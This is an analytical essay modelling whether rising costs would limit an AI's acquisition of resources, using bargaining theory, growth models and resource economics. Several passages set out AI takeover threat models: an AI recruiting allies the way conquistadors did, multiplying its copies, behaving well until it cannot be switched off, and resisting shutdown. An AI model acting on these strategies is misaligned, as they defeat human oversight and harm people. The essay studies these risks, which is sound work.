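Distance also protects defenders. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding argued that a country's strength declines the further from home it has to fight, because it must move and supply its forces. He called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose two countries have strengths of A and B at home, lie a distance D apart, and each lose s units of strength per thousand kilometres. They are equally strong at a distance from the first country of

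D/2 + (A − B)/(2s)

If the countries are 6,000 kilometres apart, with strengths of 100 and 60 and an s of 10, the stronger one dominates the first 5,000 kilometres. It needs another 20 units of strength to advance each further thousand kilometres. At a strength of 120, it can defeat the weaker country even at home.

Software can cross 6,000 kilometres in a fraction of a second, so an AI's ability to plan or to attack computer networks may hardly decline with distance. Its robots, chips and power stations would still need transport and protection. Boulding's gradient would therefore limit some kinds of AI expansion much more than others.

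### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

Fighting destroys resources that the two sides could have shared. The political scientist James Fearon used this fact in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to ask why wars happen at all. Let the disputed resources be worth 1, let p be side A's chance of winning them all, and let cA and cB be what a war would cost each side. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both sides prefer peace if A receives any share between

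p − cA and p + cB

If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost A 10 per cent and B 15 per cent of what is at stake, both sides would do better with any deal that gives A between 50 and 75 per cent. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so the more destructive a war would be, the more possible deals there are.

A strong agent may therefore get resources by threatening to fight. If A starts with 30 per cent, B would rather hand over another 20 percentage points than go to war. But A cannot credibly threaten war if it already holds 55 per cent, because war is worth only 50 per cent to it. Human resistance can thus limit what an AI acquires even if nobody fights, because the more the AI expects to lose in a war, the smaller the share it will accept to avoid one.

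### Why humans and AI might not reach one

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to a possible conflict between humanity and AI systems with incompatible goals. He considers only AIs that are about as powerful as humans, because a vastly stronger one would lose so little by fighting that it would have little reason to bargain.

Deals can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. With the costs from the last example, if the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and humans put it at 30, the AI insists on a share of at least 60 per cent, but humans offer at most 45. The range of deals both would accept disappears whenever the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' by more than the combined cost of war, here 25 percentage points.

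Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely. Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of military victory, and there have been no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. An AI and its opponents may also reason differently from the same evidence, and each may bluff about its strength. He recognises that if the outcome is equally hard for both sides to predict, they might be uncertain but still agree. Part of his reply is that humans are prone to overconfidence, because many will refuse to see AI systems as agents they need to bargain with.

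Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a deal. This commitment problem is especially severe when one side is getting stronger. Suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 1, and a war in the first round decides who gets the resources in both. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now and will have a 90 per cent chance in the second round.

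If humans fight now, they can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they keep the peace, the AI will later demand at least 0.8, its value of fighting then, which leaves them at most 0.2. Even if the AI gives them everything in the first round, they get at most 1.2 in total, so they prefer to fight now. The AI would promise to ask for less later, but nothing would hold it to the promise. If the AI's chance of winning later rose only to 60 per cent, humans could get as much as 1.5 from peace, and the two sides could reach an agreement.

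The speed of the change therefore matters a lot. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to gain strength quickly: more data and computing make models better, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help improve AI. He cites a later argument by Fearon that rational opponents may be able to keep adjusting their deal if power shifts gradually, but a sudden jump leaves them no time to do so.

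Some deals are also hard to keep because the deals themselves shift power between the parties. Goldstein's examples are deals over an AI's right to improve itself and over a switch that lets humans turn it off. Large purchases of computing power could have the same effect, because whoever sells the machines loses some ability to resist the buyer's next demand. An AI trying to acquire inputs that add to its power may therefore meet far more resistance than their price or usefulness would suggest.

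Goldstein adds that limits on war often rely on landmarks that both sides recognise, such as borders, cities and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have none of these, so even opponents who want a limited war could end up fighting a total one. He proposes measuring AI abilities better, capping how fast they increase, making AI systems more like humans and giving them a part in democratic politics.

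### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a similar conflict but suggest a legal remedy. They argue that humans and misaligned AIs are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Humans want to switch off an AI that uses resources for goals they don't share. The AI resists because it can't achieve its goals once it is off, and its resistance gives humans more reason to act quickly.

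Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein also reject a simple right not to be switched off, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it and any gain to AIs would be an equal loss to humans. They propose instead letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts could not enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since nobody would be left to sue, but they could enforce ordinary exchanges, such as computing power for a cancer treatment. Each exchange would give both sides something to lose.

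For example, suppose an AI gains 5 a year from trading with humans and values each year at 95 per cent of the year before. All future trade is then worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. If a successful attack would bring a single gain of 60, the AI gains more by continuing to trade. If humans have less to offer and trade is worth only 2 a year, its total value falls to 40 and the AI gains more by attacking.

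The proposal therefore depends on how long people can offer an AI something it can't get more easily without them. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work will keep some value for longer than many expect. The proposal is also in tension with Goldstein's other argument, in which he gives a growing imbalance of power as one of the main reasons deals break down. An AI that owns property and profits from every exchange will grow richer and probably more powerful. Economic rights might still work if humans get enough of the gains to keep up, but trade doesn't guarantee this.

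### Victories that bring allies

Resistance can also collapse, although all of this suggests that taking more should become harder and harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, disputes that an AI starting in one laboratory would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean each overcame much larger powers within a few years. They had better weapons and armour, but their advantages were far from overwhelming. Many of the Spaniards in Mexico exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

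Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as "a diplomatic process" of persuading people to obey. An attacker can win a small victory, use it to recruit allies, and fight the next battle with their help. In the discussion after his talk, he says that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army while it was still fighting the Aztecs. In the contest function, each victory both raised x and lowered y.

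Suppose the ten countries don't unite, and an aggressor adds the strength of every country it defeats to its own. It fights the first war with a strength of 10 against 10, the second with 20 against 10, and so on. With m at 2, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning the first war, 80 per cent the second and 90 per cent the third. Its chance of winning all nine is 30 per cent, compared with about one per cent against a united coalition. If it wins the first three, its chance of winning the other six is 84 per cent.

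The history also gives reasons for doubt. Kokotajlo says that Cortés and Pizarro came close to disaster, and guesses that six to twelve other expeditions wandered the Americas, found little and died. Anyone who studies only the famous conquerors will overestimate how often such attempts succeed. Some commenters on his talk question whether the conquerors' victories won them their allies. Peoples in Mexico were already hostile to each other and looking for outside help, so Cortés could join an existing conflict. An attacker may find fewer recruits in a more united society.

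Another commenter asked why no empire has taken the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that communication becomes harder over long distances and that people are less united once their enemies are weak and far away. A third participant had found that large premodern empires seldom grew beyond about 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached roughly 110 million and split apart within a generation.

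Those limits may be weaker for AI. Copies of one system could share goals and communicate almost instantly, like the company of like-minded workers that Dai imagined. They might still disagree if their training or experience made them different. An empire of machines would also need many human helpers at first, who could change sides.

### Outnumbering people

An AI might also overcome resistance by growing in number, without persuading anyone. Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training could use the same machines to run many copies. If training takes as much computing as running 300 million copies for a year, the developer could then run that many for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If each copy could do the work of a skilled person at a computer, their earnings would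 pay for more machines and more copies.

The contest function measures effort, though, and a copy that can only write software adds less to a war than a soldier or a factory does. Humans also own the machines and could switch them off. But companies and armies may put AI in charge of vehicles, factories and weapons because it is useful. An AI with hostile aims would then have reason to behave well until it had enough machines that people could not easily shut down. By then, AI systems would supply much of the effort people relied on for defence, and if those systems changed sides, x would rise as y fell.

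### A barrier to cross

If resistance rises and then collapses, so does the cost of taking more. Suppose an agent could take a resource divided into ten equal parts, each worth 8 to it, and the parts cost 2, 5, 10, 16, 12, 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1 in turn. An agent that compares only the next part's cost with its value would stop after two parts, with a net gain of 9. If it continued, it would have a net loss of 5 after the fifth part but a net gain of 20 after taking everything.

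The agent also has to get through the middle stage, where taking more resources costs the most. If failure would leave it 5 worse off, and it is risk-neutral in resources, it should try only if its chance of success is above 56 per cent. If failure would leave it 50 worse off, because its opponents would take what it already had, the chance would have to be above 84 per cent. The risk of detection also counts against trying when people notice an attempt before resistance has started to weaken.

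Whether the cost ever falls depends partly on how decisive a lead is. Suppose two sides split some resources according to the contest function, then put everything they received into the next round. Each round raises the ratio between their holdings to the power m. If m is 2, a side that begins 10 per cent ahead is 21 per cent ahead after one round and holds over 95 per cent of the resources after five. If m is 0.5, the lead shrinks each round until the two sides are nearly equal.

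Opposition to data centres shows no sign of such a collapse. Developers have won many disputes, but there is little evidence that their victories have turned opponents into supporters, and a permit in one county gives a company no authority over voters in the next. Temporary bans may expire and people may get used to the buildings, but for now the costs of lawful resistance still appear to be rising.

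Where resistance can collapse, defenders gain most by uniting early. If the first two of the nine countries fight the aggressor together, it has a strength of 10 against their 20, and its chance of conquering all nine falls from 30 to 15 per cent. If the last two unite instead, the chance falls only to 29 per cent.

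## Making inputs instead of obtaining them from others

An agent that makes its own chips, power plants and robots doesn't have to outbid other buyers for them or take them by force. If it only buys out its direct suppliers, it is still exposed to rising prices for the inputs those suppliers buy. To escape rising prices completely, its factories would have to make all their own inputs and also build more factories.

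### Von Neumann's growth model

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, John von Neumann (1945) worked out how fast an economy that makes its own inputs can grow. Each process in his model uses up some goods and produces others a year later, with constant returns. Workers consume only necessities, and everything else goes back into production.

Suppose that smelting a tonne of metal wears out one machine, and that building a machine takes a quarter of a tonne of metal. In a year, an agent with 200 machines and 100 tonnes of metal can use the machines to smelt 200 tonnes and the metal to build 400 machines. It then has twice as much of both without buying anything, and if it does the same every year, it has 1,024 times as much after ten years.

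The agent needs the right mix, however. If it starts with 100 machines and 100 tonnes, it ends the year with 400 machines but still only 100 tonnes of metal. The whole economy can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing good, so its growth factor is

α = the smallest value, over all goods, of (amount produced)/(amount used up)

Von Neumann proved that the highest α an economy can sustain depends only on the processes available to it. In the example it is 2, whether the agent owns 200 machines or 200 million. The agent now produces each additional bundle itself, so with constant returns the thousandth bundle takes no more inputs than the first, and rising prices from outside suppliers don't slow the agent's growth.

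Von Neumann got this result by assuming that labour and natural resources can expand without limit. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, point out that scarcity plays no role in his paper. Robots that can do any human job would make the assumption about labour realistic, but they would not create more land or ore.

### How fast machines could copy themselves

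In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applies von Neumann's method to the American economy, using government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. The growth rates below come from his longer series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and are for factories that run around the clock except for maintenance. Growth compounds continuously, so a rate of 0.69 means one doubling a year.

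| Assumptions, added one at a time | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing replace labour at their estimated cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

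Today's economies take roughly 30 years to double. Binder argues that they grow more slowly because extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital. An economy that can build its own workers can reinvest far more. These rates depend on complete automation, at least in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing, and don't show when that will happen.

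### Ricardo's two margins

The agent still has to obtain whatever its factories can't make. David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), explained how the cost of such things rises, using farmland as his example. Spending £1,000 on labour and capital yields 100 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) on the best land, 90 on the second-best and 80 on the third-best. Spending a second £1,000 on the best land yields another 85. Farmers who want more and more corn will therefore spend their money in this order:

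| Where the next £1,000 goes | Extra corn | Cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Best land | 100 quarters | £10.00 |
| Second-best land | 90 quarters | £11.11 |
| Best land again | 85 quarters | £11.76 |
| Third-best land | 80 quarters | £12.50 |

Economists call the move to worse land the extensive margin and the more intensive use of good land the intensive margin. Farmers choose whichever is cheaper, so the two margins together form a single rising supply curve.

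If all the corn sells for what the last of it cost to grow, buyers pay £4,437.50 for corn that cost £4,000. The difference goes to the owners of the better land as rent. An agent that owned all the land would not pay this rent, but the last quarter of corn would still cost it 25 per cent more to grow than the first.

Kurz and Salvadori quote an 1814 letter in which Ricardo considered what would happen without this scarcity, in effect applying the free-bundle test to a single missing input. He wrote that profits would never fall if Britain could "tack a piece of fresh fertile land to our Island" every time its capital grew.

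### Copper and oil

Copper is a mineral example of Ricardo's extensive margin. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the economy's capital therefore means mining about as much copper again, from poorer ore.

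| Size of economy | Copper in the poorest ore used | Rock per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.50% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 |

The last row is doubtful because ten times today's copper would be 8,000 million tonnes, and the world's remaining resources, including undiscovered ones, are estimated at only 5,000 to 6,000 million. In rock with less than about 0.1 per cent copper, the metal no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

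Even so, copper probably wouldn't stop the expansion. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust and can replace copper in most electrical uses, although the wires have to be thicker. Mining is also a small part of the economy, so even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75.

Oil is a bigger problem. A barrel costs about $27 to produce from onshore fields in the Middle East, $43 from deep water, $55 from American shale, $65 from oil sands and $90 from the Arctic. Oil companies can also expand on the intensive margin by forcing more oil out of old fields. But building an economy five times as large would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, and only about 1,500 billion remain.

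The economy would have to switch to other energy sources, which need more capital. The growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a commenter that four hours of storage is not enough, so the solar figure is too optimistic. Even at half the solar rate, the economy would double in about three years.

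### One input that cannot be copied

Suppose an agent makes every input itself except one, such as land with good grid access, which accounts for 5 per cent of the cost of a bundle and has a supply elasticity of 0.5. By the cost-share formula, the price of a bundle at first rises by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1 per cent, for each 1 per cent of growth. With a fixed recipe, the price then rises faster, as in the earlier example of chips and power.

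In the table below, the first bundle costs 100. Every bundle yields 100 a year, and the agent reinvests the full yield. The agent keeps the sites it owns, so it pays the higher price only for new ones.

| Bundles owned | Price of a new bundle | Scarce input's share of the price | Price rise for 1% more bundles | Annual growth rate at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 0.10% | 100% |
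| 2 | 115 | 17% | 0.35% | 87% |
| 4 | 175 | 46% | 0.91% | 57% |
| 8 | 415 | 77% | 1.54% | 24% |
| 16 | 1,375 | 93% | 1.86% | 7% |

Every bundle remains as productive as the first, yet growth nearly stops after four doublings. If the agent could substitute other inputs easily enough to keep the scarce one at 5 per cent of costs, a unit of capacity would cost only 132 at sixteen times the original size, and growth would still be 76 per cent. How easily an agent can do without a scarce input may therefore matter more than how scarce it is.

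### Starting with other people's machines

A self-copying industry has to start with inputs made by others. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the present American economy, which produces too few machines and too little metal for rapid growth. With full automation and factories running their current hours, energy output takes 4.3 years to double, but only 1.9 years to double again.

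Shortages of particular parts could cause longer delays. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, limits production to roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is about 30 times current output, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. But Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years, which would take 40 years to build at the present limit. Some of his commenters think advanced chips would be a worse bottleneck. Binder doubts it, but says he has not investigated the question in detail.

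The initial purchases don't have to be large, however. In a simpler version of Binder's model, investors put a fixed share of the country's output into a separate automated industry, which reinvests everything it makes. The industry matches the rest of the economy in about five years if they invest 13 per cent, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1 per cent. Investing 1/130 as much each year makes the wait only about 2.4 times as long because the industry produces most of its own growth.

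For the United States, 0.1 per cent of output is about $30 billion a year, less than Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A buyer of that size would have little effect on most prices. So if a patient agent can buy every kind of machine it needs, having to buy the first ones delays it more than it limits its eventual size. If one kind is missing, von Neumann's formula applies and the whole industry is held up until the agent has it.

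### Factories in plain sight

Factories also occupy land that people claim, and neighbours who oppose a data centre may oppose a robot factory too. An agent can hide software more easily than a steelworks and its power station, so people who object have time to act while the industry is still small.

Binder thinks regulation would slow such an industry but very probably wouldn't stop it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States banned them, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Any country that allowed the robots would become far richer within a few years, so he expects at least one to allow them.

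He may be right that somebody would agree, but permission to build could then become scarce, as fertile land is. The agent would first fill the places where it is welcome. After that, it would have to crowd more factories into them or pay more to build where people are less willing to have them. A host country also has to protect the industry from rivals, who may prefer to act before it has doubled several more times.

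### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country that makes its own inputs could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Von Neumann's model doesn't imply that this would happen, because two countries that both double every year keep the same relative size. If one country starts doubling two years before the others, its size relative to theirs quadruples, but the ratio stops rising once they start doubling too.

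Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if growth kept accelerating as economies became larger. It argues that AGI would allow countries to turn output into more labour, which would produce still more output, and that this would combine with other feedbacks to raise the growth rate continuously. If a country's growth rate is k times its output, an initial output of Y becomes

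Y/(1 − kYt)

after t years. With a k of 0.001, a country with an output of 60 starts by growing at 6 per cent a year, and a country with an output of 40 starts at 4 per cent. After ten years their outputs are 150 and 67. After sixteen years they are 1,500 and 111, so the larger country's share has risen from 60 to 93 per cent.

Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. Forethought therefore thinks a country or group of allies would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It considers such a share plausible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

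No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. For example, Forethought notes that the United States would have to rediscover all the progress made by ASML, the Dutch company that supplies machines for making advanced chips. But a country whose output fell to a third of its former level would recover in about nineteen months if its output then doubled every year.

Forethought considers copying a more serious objection. Countries that are behind can steal or imitate inventions, and American AI companies would have good reason to sell their services abroad. AI systems might direct workers in German factories, for instance, so that many of the new robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The United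 States and its allies might make this effort against authoritarian countries, or a small group might make it after a coup.

Forethought also considers whether a single company could come to own more physical capital than the rest of the world. Suppose a company had a monopoly on advanced AI, $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before a competitor caught up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled once a year, Forethought's own estimate for soon after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion. Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would overtake the rest of the world, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

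### Unclaimed resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Nobody owns the rest, so a country that could collect it would not have to buy it from anyone or persuade its neighbours to agree. Forethought suggests that a country with a temporary lead could use that lead to seize almost all the resources of the solar system.

Other countries might want the new resources too, and Forethought leaves open whether the winner would take everything. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of them, especially if the others saw the danger and responded. It might get much more if arriving first were a large advantage. The contest function shows how much the winner's share could vary. If two countries compete with efforts of 60 and 40, the stronger one gets 60 per cent when m is 1, 84 per cent when m is 4 and 96 per cent when m is 8.

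Even a proportional division could make a lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output because its technology is better. The others will catch up in technology once it runs out of things to invent. But if it has claimed 90 per cent of the solar system by then, it will still be ahead of them.

### The cost of launching probes

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose surrounding the sun with solar collectors and using the energy to launch self-copying probes at distant galaxies. Each probe would build more machines from whatever material it found, so the sender would have to supply only the first one. The title refers to how long the sun takes to emit enough energy for the launches. Humanity would take about 13 billion years to use that much energy at its present rate, but it is less than 0.1% of what an agent collecting all the sun's output would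 receive in a year.

The cost could be much higher, because a probe has to carry the fuel it needs to stop. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe’s Mass* credits Oliver Habryka with noticing that Armstrong and Sandberg may have been too optimistic about how much braking each kilogram of fuel can provide, which depends on how fast the engine expels its exhaust. The table shows how much mass must leave for each kilogram that arrives, calculated with the relativistic rocket equation.

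| Exhaust speed, compared with light | Stopping from half the speed of light | Stopping from a tenth of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 243 kg | 2.7 kg |
| 5% | 59,049 kg | 7.4 kg |
| 2% | 850 billion kg | 151 kg |

The energy needed for a launch grows in proportion to this mass. If six hours of the sun's output were enough to launch the half-light-speed probes with the best engine in the table, the middle engine would need about two months of that output and the worst about 2.4 million years. An agent with poor engines could still get enough energy to send probes at a tenth of the speed of light. As with factories, the need for so many resources comes largely from haste. However, slow probes can never reach the most distant galaxies, which the expansion of the universe is carrying away.

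### The cubic limit

Growth would eventually slow down even if probes cost nothing. If they spread in every direction at a constant speed v, the volume they have reached after t years is

(4/3)π(vt)³

The volume the probes have reached grows with the cube of t, the number of years since the first launch. To double the volume, the probes have to travel 26 per cent further, so each doubling takes 26 per cent of the time that has already passed. The growth rate is 3/t, or 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.03 per cent after ten thousand years. Faster probes would reach a larger volume by any given date, but the volume would grow at the same percentage rate.

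Exponential growth must therefore end, but an economy could double many times first. The sun emits about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, enough for 44 doublings. An economy that doubled every year would use all of it in about 44 years. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take more than eight years to reach the nearest star, and by then the economy would need the output of over 256 suns to keep doubling. It could grow for a while longer by using energy more efficiently, but physical limits would eventually stop that too.

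*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing alien civilisations with human ones. If aliens face the same problems of development as people, they can't sustain exponential expansion, which might explain why nobody has seen them. The geometry is a firmer reason to think exponential growth ends, because it doesn't depend on aliens resembling humans. But it can't explain why nobody has seen aliens, because probes spreading at half the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about 200,000 years, a short time compared with its age of more than ten billion years.

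## Whether acquisition costs would bound an AI's expansion

Physics may allow an AI to grow for a very long time, but it could stop far earlier if each addition came to cost more than it was worth. The argument that it would stop has four premises:

1. Using more input bundles gives constant returns.
2. The marginal cost of acquiring a bundle keeps rising.
3. That cost eventually exceeds what the extra output is worth to the AI.
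4. The AI cannot flatten the cost curve.

If all four are true, acquisition costs stop the AI's expansion at a finite size, but that size could be five data centres or five billion.

### Where the buying stops

Suppose the price of a bundle is q^(1/e), which is the earlier supply formula with *a* equal to 1. Each bundle produces one unit of output, worth v to the AI. The AI pays the same price for every bundle, so its marginal outlay is (1 + 1/e)·q^(1/e). It stops buying when this equals v, which happens at

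q = (v·e/(1 + e))^e

| Supply elasticity | Bundles if a unit is worth 10 | Bundles if a unit is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 44 | 178 |
| 3 | 422 | 3,375 |
| 5 | 40,188 | 1.3 million |

Every row satisfies all four premises. Doubling the value of output multiplies the quantity of resources at which the AI stops acquiring more by 2^e. Ambitious goals therefore lead an AI to acquire only slightly more when supply is steep (low e), but far more when it is flat (high e).

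Boer and colleagues estimated twenty-year elasticities of 0.86 to 2.01 for metals. At those elasticities, an AI that values a unit at 10 would stop at between 4 and 45 bundles. That would be a tight limit, but this range is not a safe prediction, because nobody has observed a buyer trying to multiply the world's output of a metal by forty. An error in the elasticity also matters more than an error in almost any other input, since raising the elasticity from 2 to 3 raises the stopping point nearly tenfold.

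### Slightly increasing returns

If returns were decreasing, the AI would stop even sooner, but the limit would come partly from production and not only from acquisition costs. Increasing returns are a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose output grows as q^1.2, so that doubling the bundles multiplies output by 2.3. With a supply elasticity of 3 and the first unit of output worth 10, the AI stops at about 14 million bundles, compared with 422 under constant returns.

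This is because total outlay grows as q^(1+1/e), or q^1.33 in this example, and output is now growing almost as fast. If output grew faster than q^1.33, the AI would have no stopping point. When supply is steeper, the limit holds under larger departures from constant returns. At an elasticity of 1, it would disappear only if doubling the bundles more than quadrupled output.

Kariel and Savagar's estimates for British industries were very close to constant returns, but those industries employ people, and Dai's company of like-minded copies might have higher returns to scale. Even slightly increasing returns would greatly raise the limit on an AI industry's expansion, and nobody has measured such an industry's returns at or near the relevant scale.

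### A cost that rises without catching up

Marginal cost can rise forever without exceeding what a bundle is worth. Suppose the qth bundle costs 9 − 8/q. The first costs 1, the second 5 and the hundredth 8.92. Every bundle costs less than 9, so an AI that values each one at 10 keeps buying. Costs behave roughly like this when a more expensive substitute is available in enormous quantities, as aluminium is for copper, because few buyers will pay much more for the scarce material than for the substitute.

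The cost may also fall again if resistance collapses or the AI starts making its own inputs. The stopping point in the table would then be where the AI waits or decides whether to risk the high-cost stage before the fall. The claim that the AI can't flatten the curve is therefore the weakest of the four premises if it covers all inputs. It is much more plausible for the few inputs that no factory can make, such as land and permission to use it. Even then, the limit depends on how much of those inputs each bundle needs.

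### An AI with nothing else to buy

The stopping point depends on the AI having another use for its money. A company that overpays for a data centre has less left for its shareholders. But an AI that cares only about becoming larger has no use for money it doesn't spend on growth.

Suppose such an AI sells all its output at a fixed price, earns r a year from each bundle and spends everything on new bundles. It keeps the bundles it already has and pays the current price, a·q^(1/e), only for new ones. Its income is rq, so its holdings grow at the rate

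dq/dt = (r/a)·q^(1−1/e)

At an elasticity of 2, an AI that starts with one bundle has (1 + rt/(2a))² bundles after t years, so its holdings eventually grow with the square of time. At an elasticity of 1, it adds the same number of bundles every year. At an elasticity of 3, its holdings eventually grow with the cube of time, as does the volume reached by the space probes. In all three cases, the holdings never stop growing, though their percentage growth rate keeps falling.

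Let *r* and *a* both be 1, so that the first bundle pays for itself in a year. Suppose an ordinary investor and the AI that reinvests everything face the same supply curve and earn the same income per bundle. If the investor discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, each bundle is worth 10 to them. At an elasticity of 2, the price reaches 10 at a hundred bundles, and the investor stops there. The AI reaches a hundred bundles after 18 years and keeps buying, although each new bundle now takes more than ten years to pay for itself.

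Wear creates a limit even for this AI. If a fraction d of its bundles wears out each year, it has to replace them at the current price, and it stops growing when replacements take up its whole income. This happens at

q = (r/(a·d))^e

If a tenth of the bundles wear out each year, the ceiling is 10 bundles at an elasticity of 1, 100 at an elasticity of 2 and 1,000 at an elasticity of 3. At the ceiling, a bundle costs as much as it earns over an average life of ten years. The table shows the AI's holdings at an elasticity of 2.

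| Years | Bundles without wear | Bundles if a tenth wear out each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 21 |
| 20 | 121 | 45 |
| 50 | 676 | 86 |
| 100 | 2,601 | 99 |

This ceiling is the same whatever the AI wants, so it is harder to escape than the earlier stopping point, but better technology can raise it. If better machines increase the yearly income from a bundle by 5 per cent a year, the ceiling at an elasticity of 2 rises by about 10 per cent a year.

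Assuming a fixed price of output favours expansion, because an AI that sells a thousand times as much will probably have to charge less. Suppose the price falls by 0.5% for each 1% increase in the AI's sales. At a supply elasticity of 2 and without wear, the AI adds one bundle a year and has 11 after ten years, compared with 36 at a fixed price. An AI that uses its output to build its own machines avoids this problem because it doesn't need customers.

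### Cheap lunches

An AI may want the resources in a place even if it doesn't care what happens there. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would try to gather resources, because resources would help them achieve it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

In their model the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each, which may use up resources or produce new ones. It picks the plan that maximizes the total value it places on the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally.

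A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that yields something new and uses up no resources permanently, though it may need some to start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. The formal definition requires every step to return whatever it used, so the panels qualify only if a single step is long enough for them to return the energy used to make them.

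Their central result, Theorem 2, is about a region to which the agent is indifferent. Let u be the value of the best outcome the agent can achieve elsewhere without resources from this region. Suppose the region offers a cheap lunch that yields enough resources for a plan elsewhere worth more than u, and that the lunch needs only resources which that plan leaves unused. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This is because a plan that takes nothing from the region achieves at most u elsewhere, and the agent is indifferent to what happens in the region itself, so the plan with the lunch is better.

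An agent that cares a little about a region will still take resources from it if they would add more value elsewhere than the agent could lose through changes to the region. For example, if the best and worst states of a forest differ by 5 in value to the agent, and the timber would add 6 elsewhere, every optimal plan takes something from the forest.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a string of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. If it wants ones in every region except one that it doesn't care about, it burns all of that region's digits, or all but one. This holds only if the other regions start with at least as many zeros as that region has digits. If they had only ten zeros in total, the agent would gain nothing by burning more than ten digits.

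The theorem assumes a net gain and doesn't prove there will be one. A cheap lunch is defined as a way of getting more resources than one uses. If seizing a region's resources uses up more than they yield, the region offers no cheap lunch and the theorem doesn't apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this when they write that the agent will strip a region "whenever doing so yields net resources".

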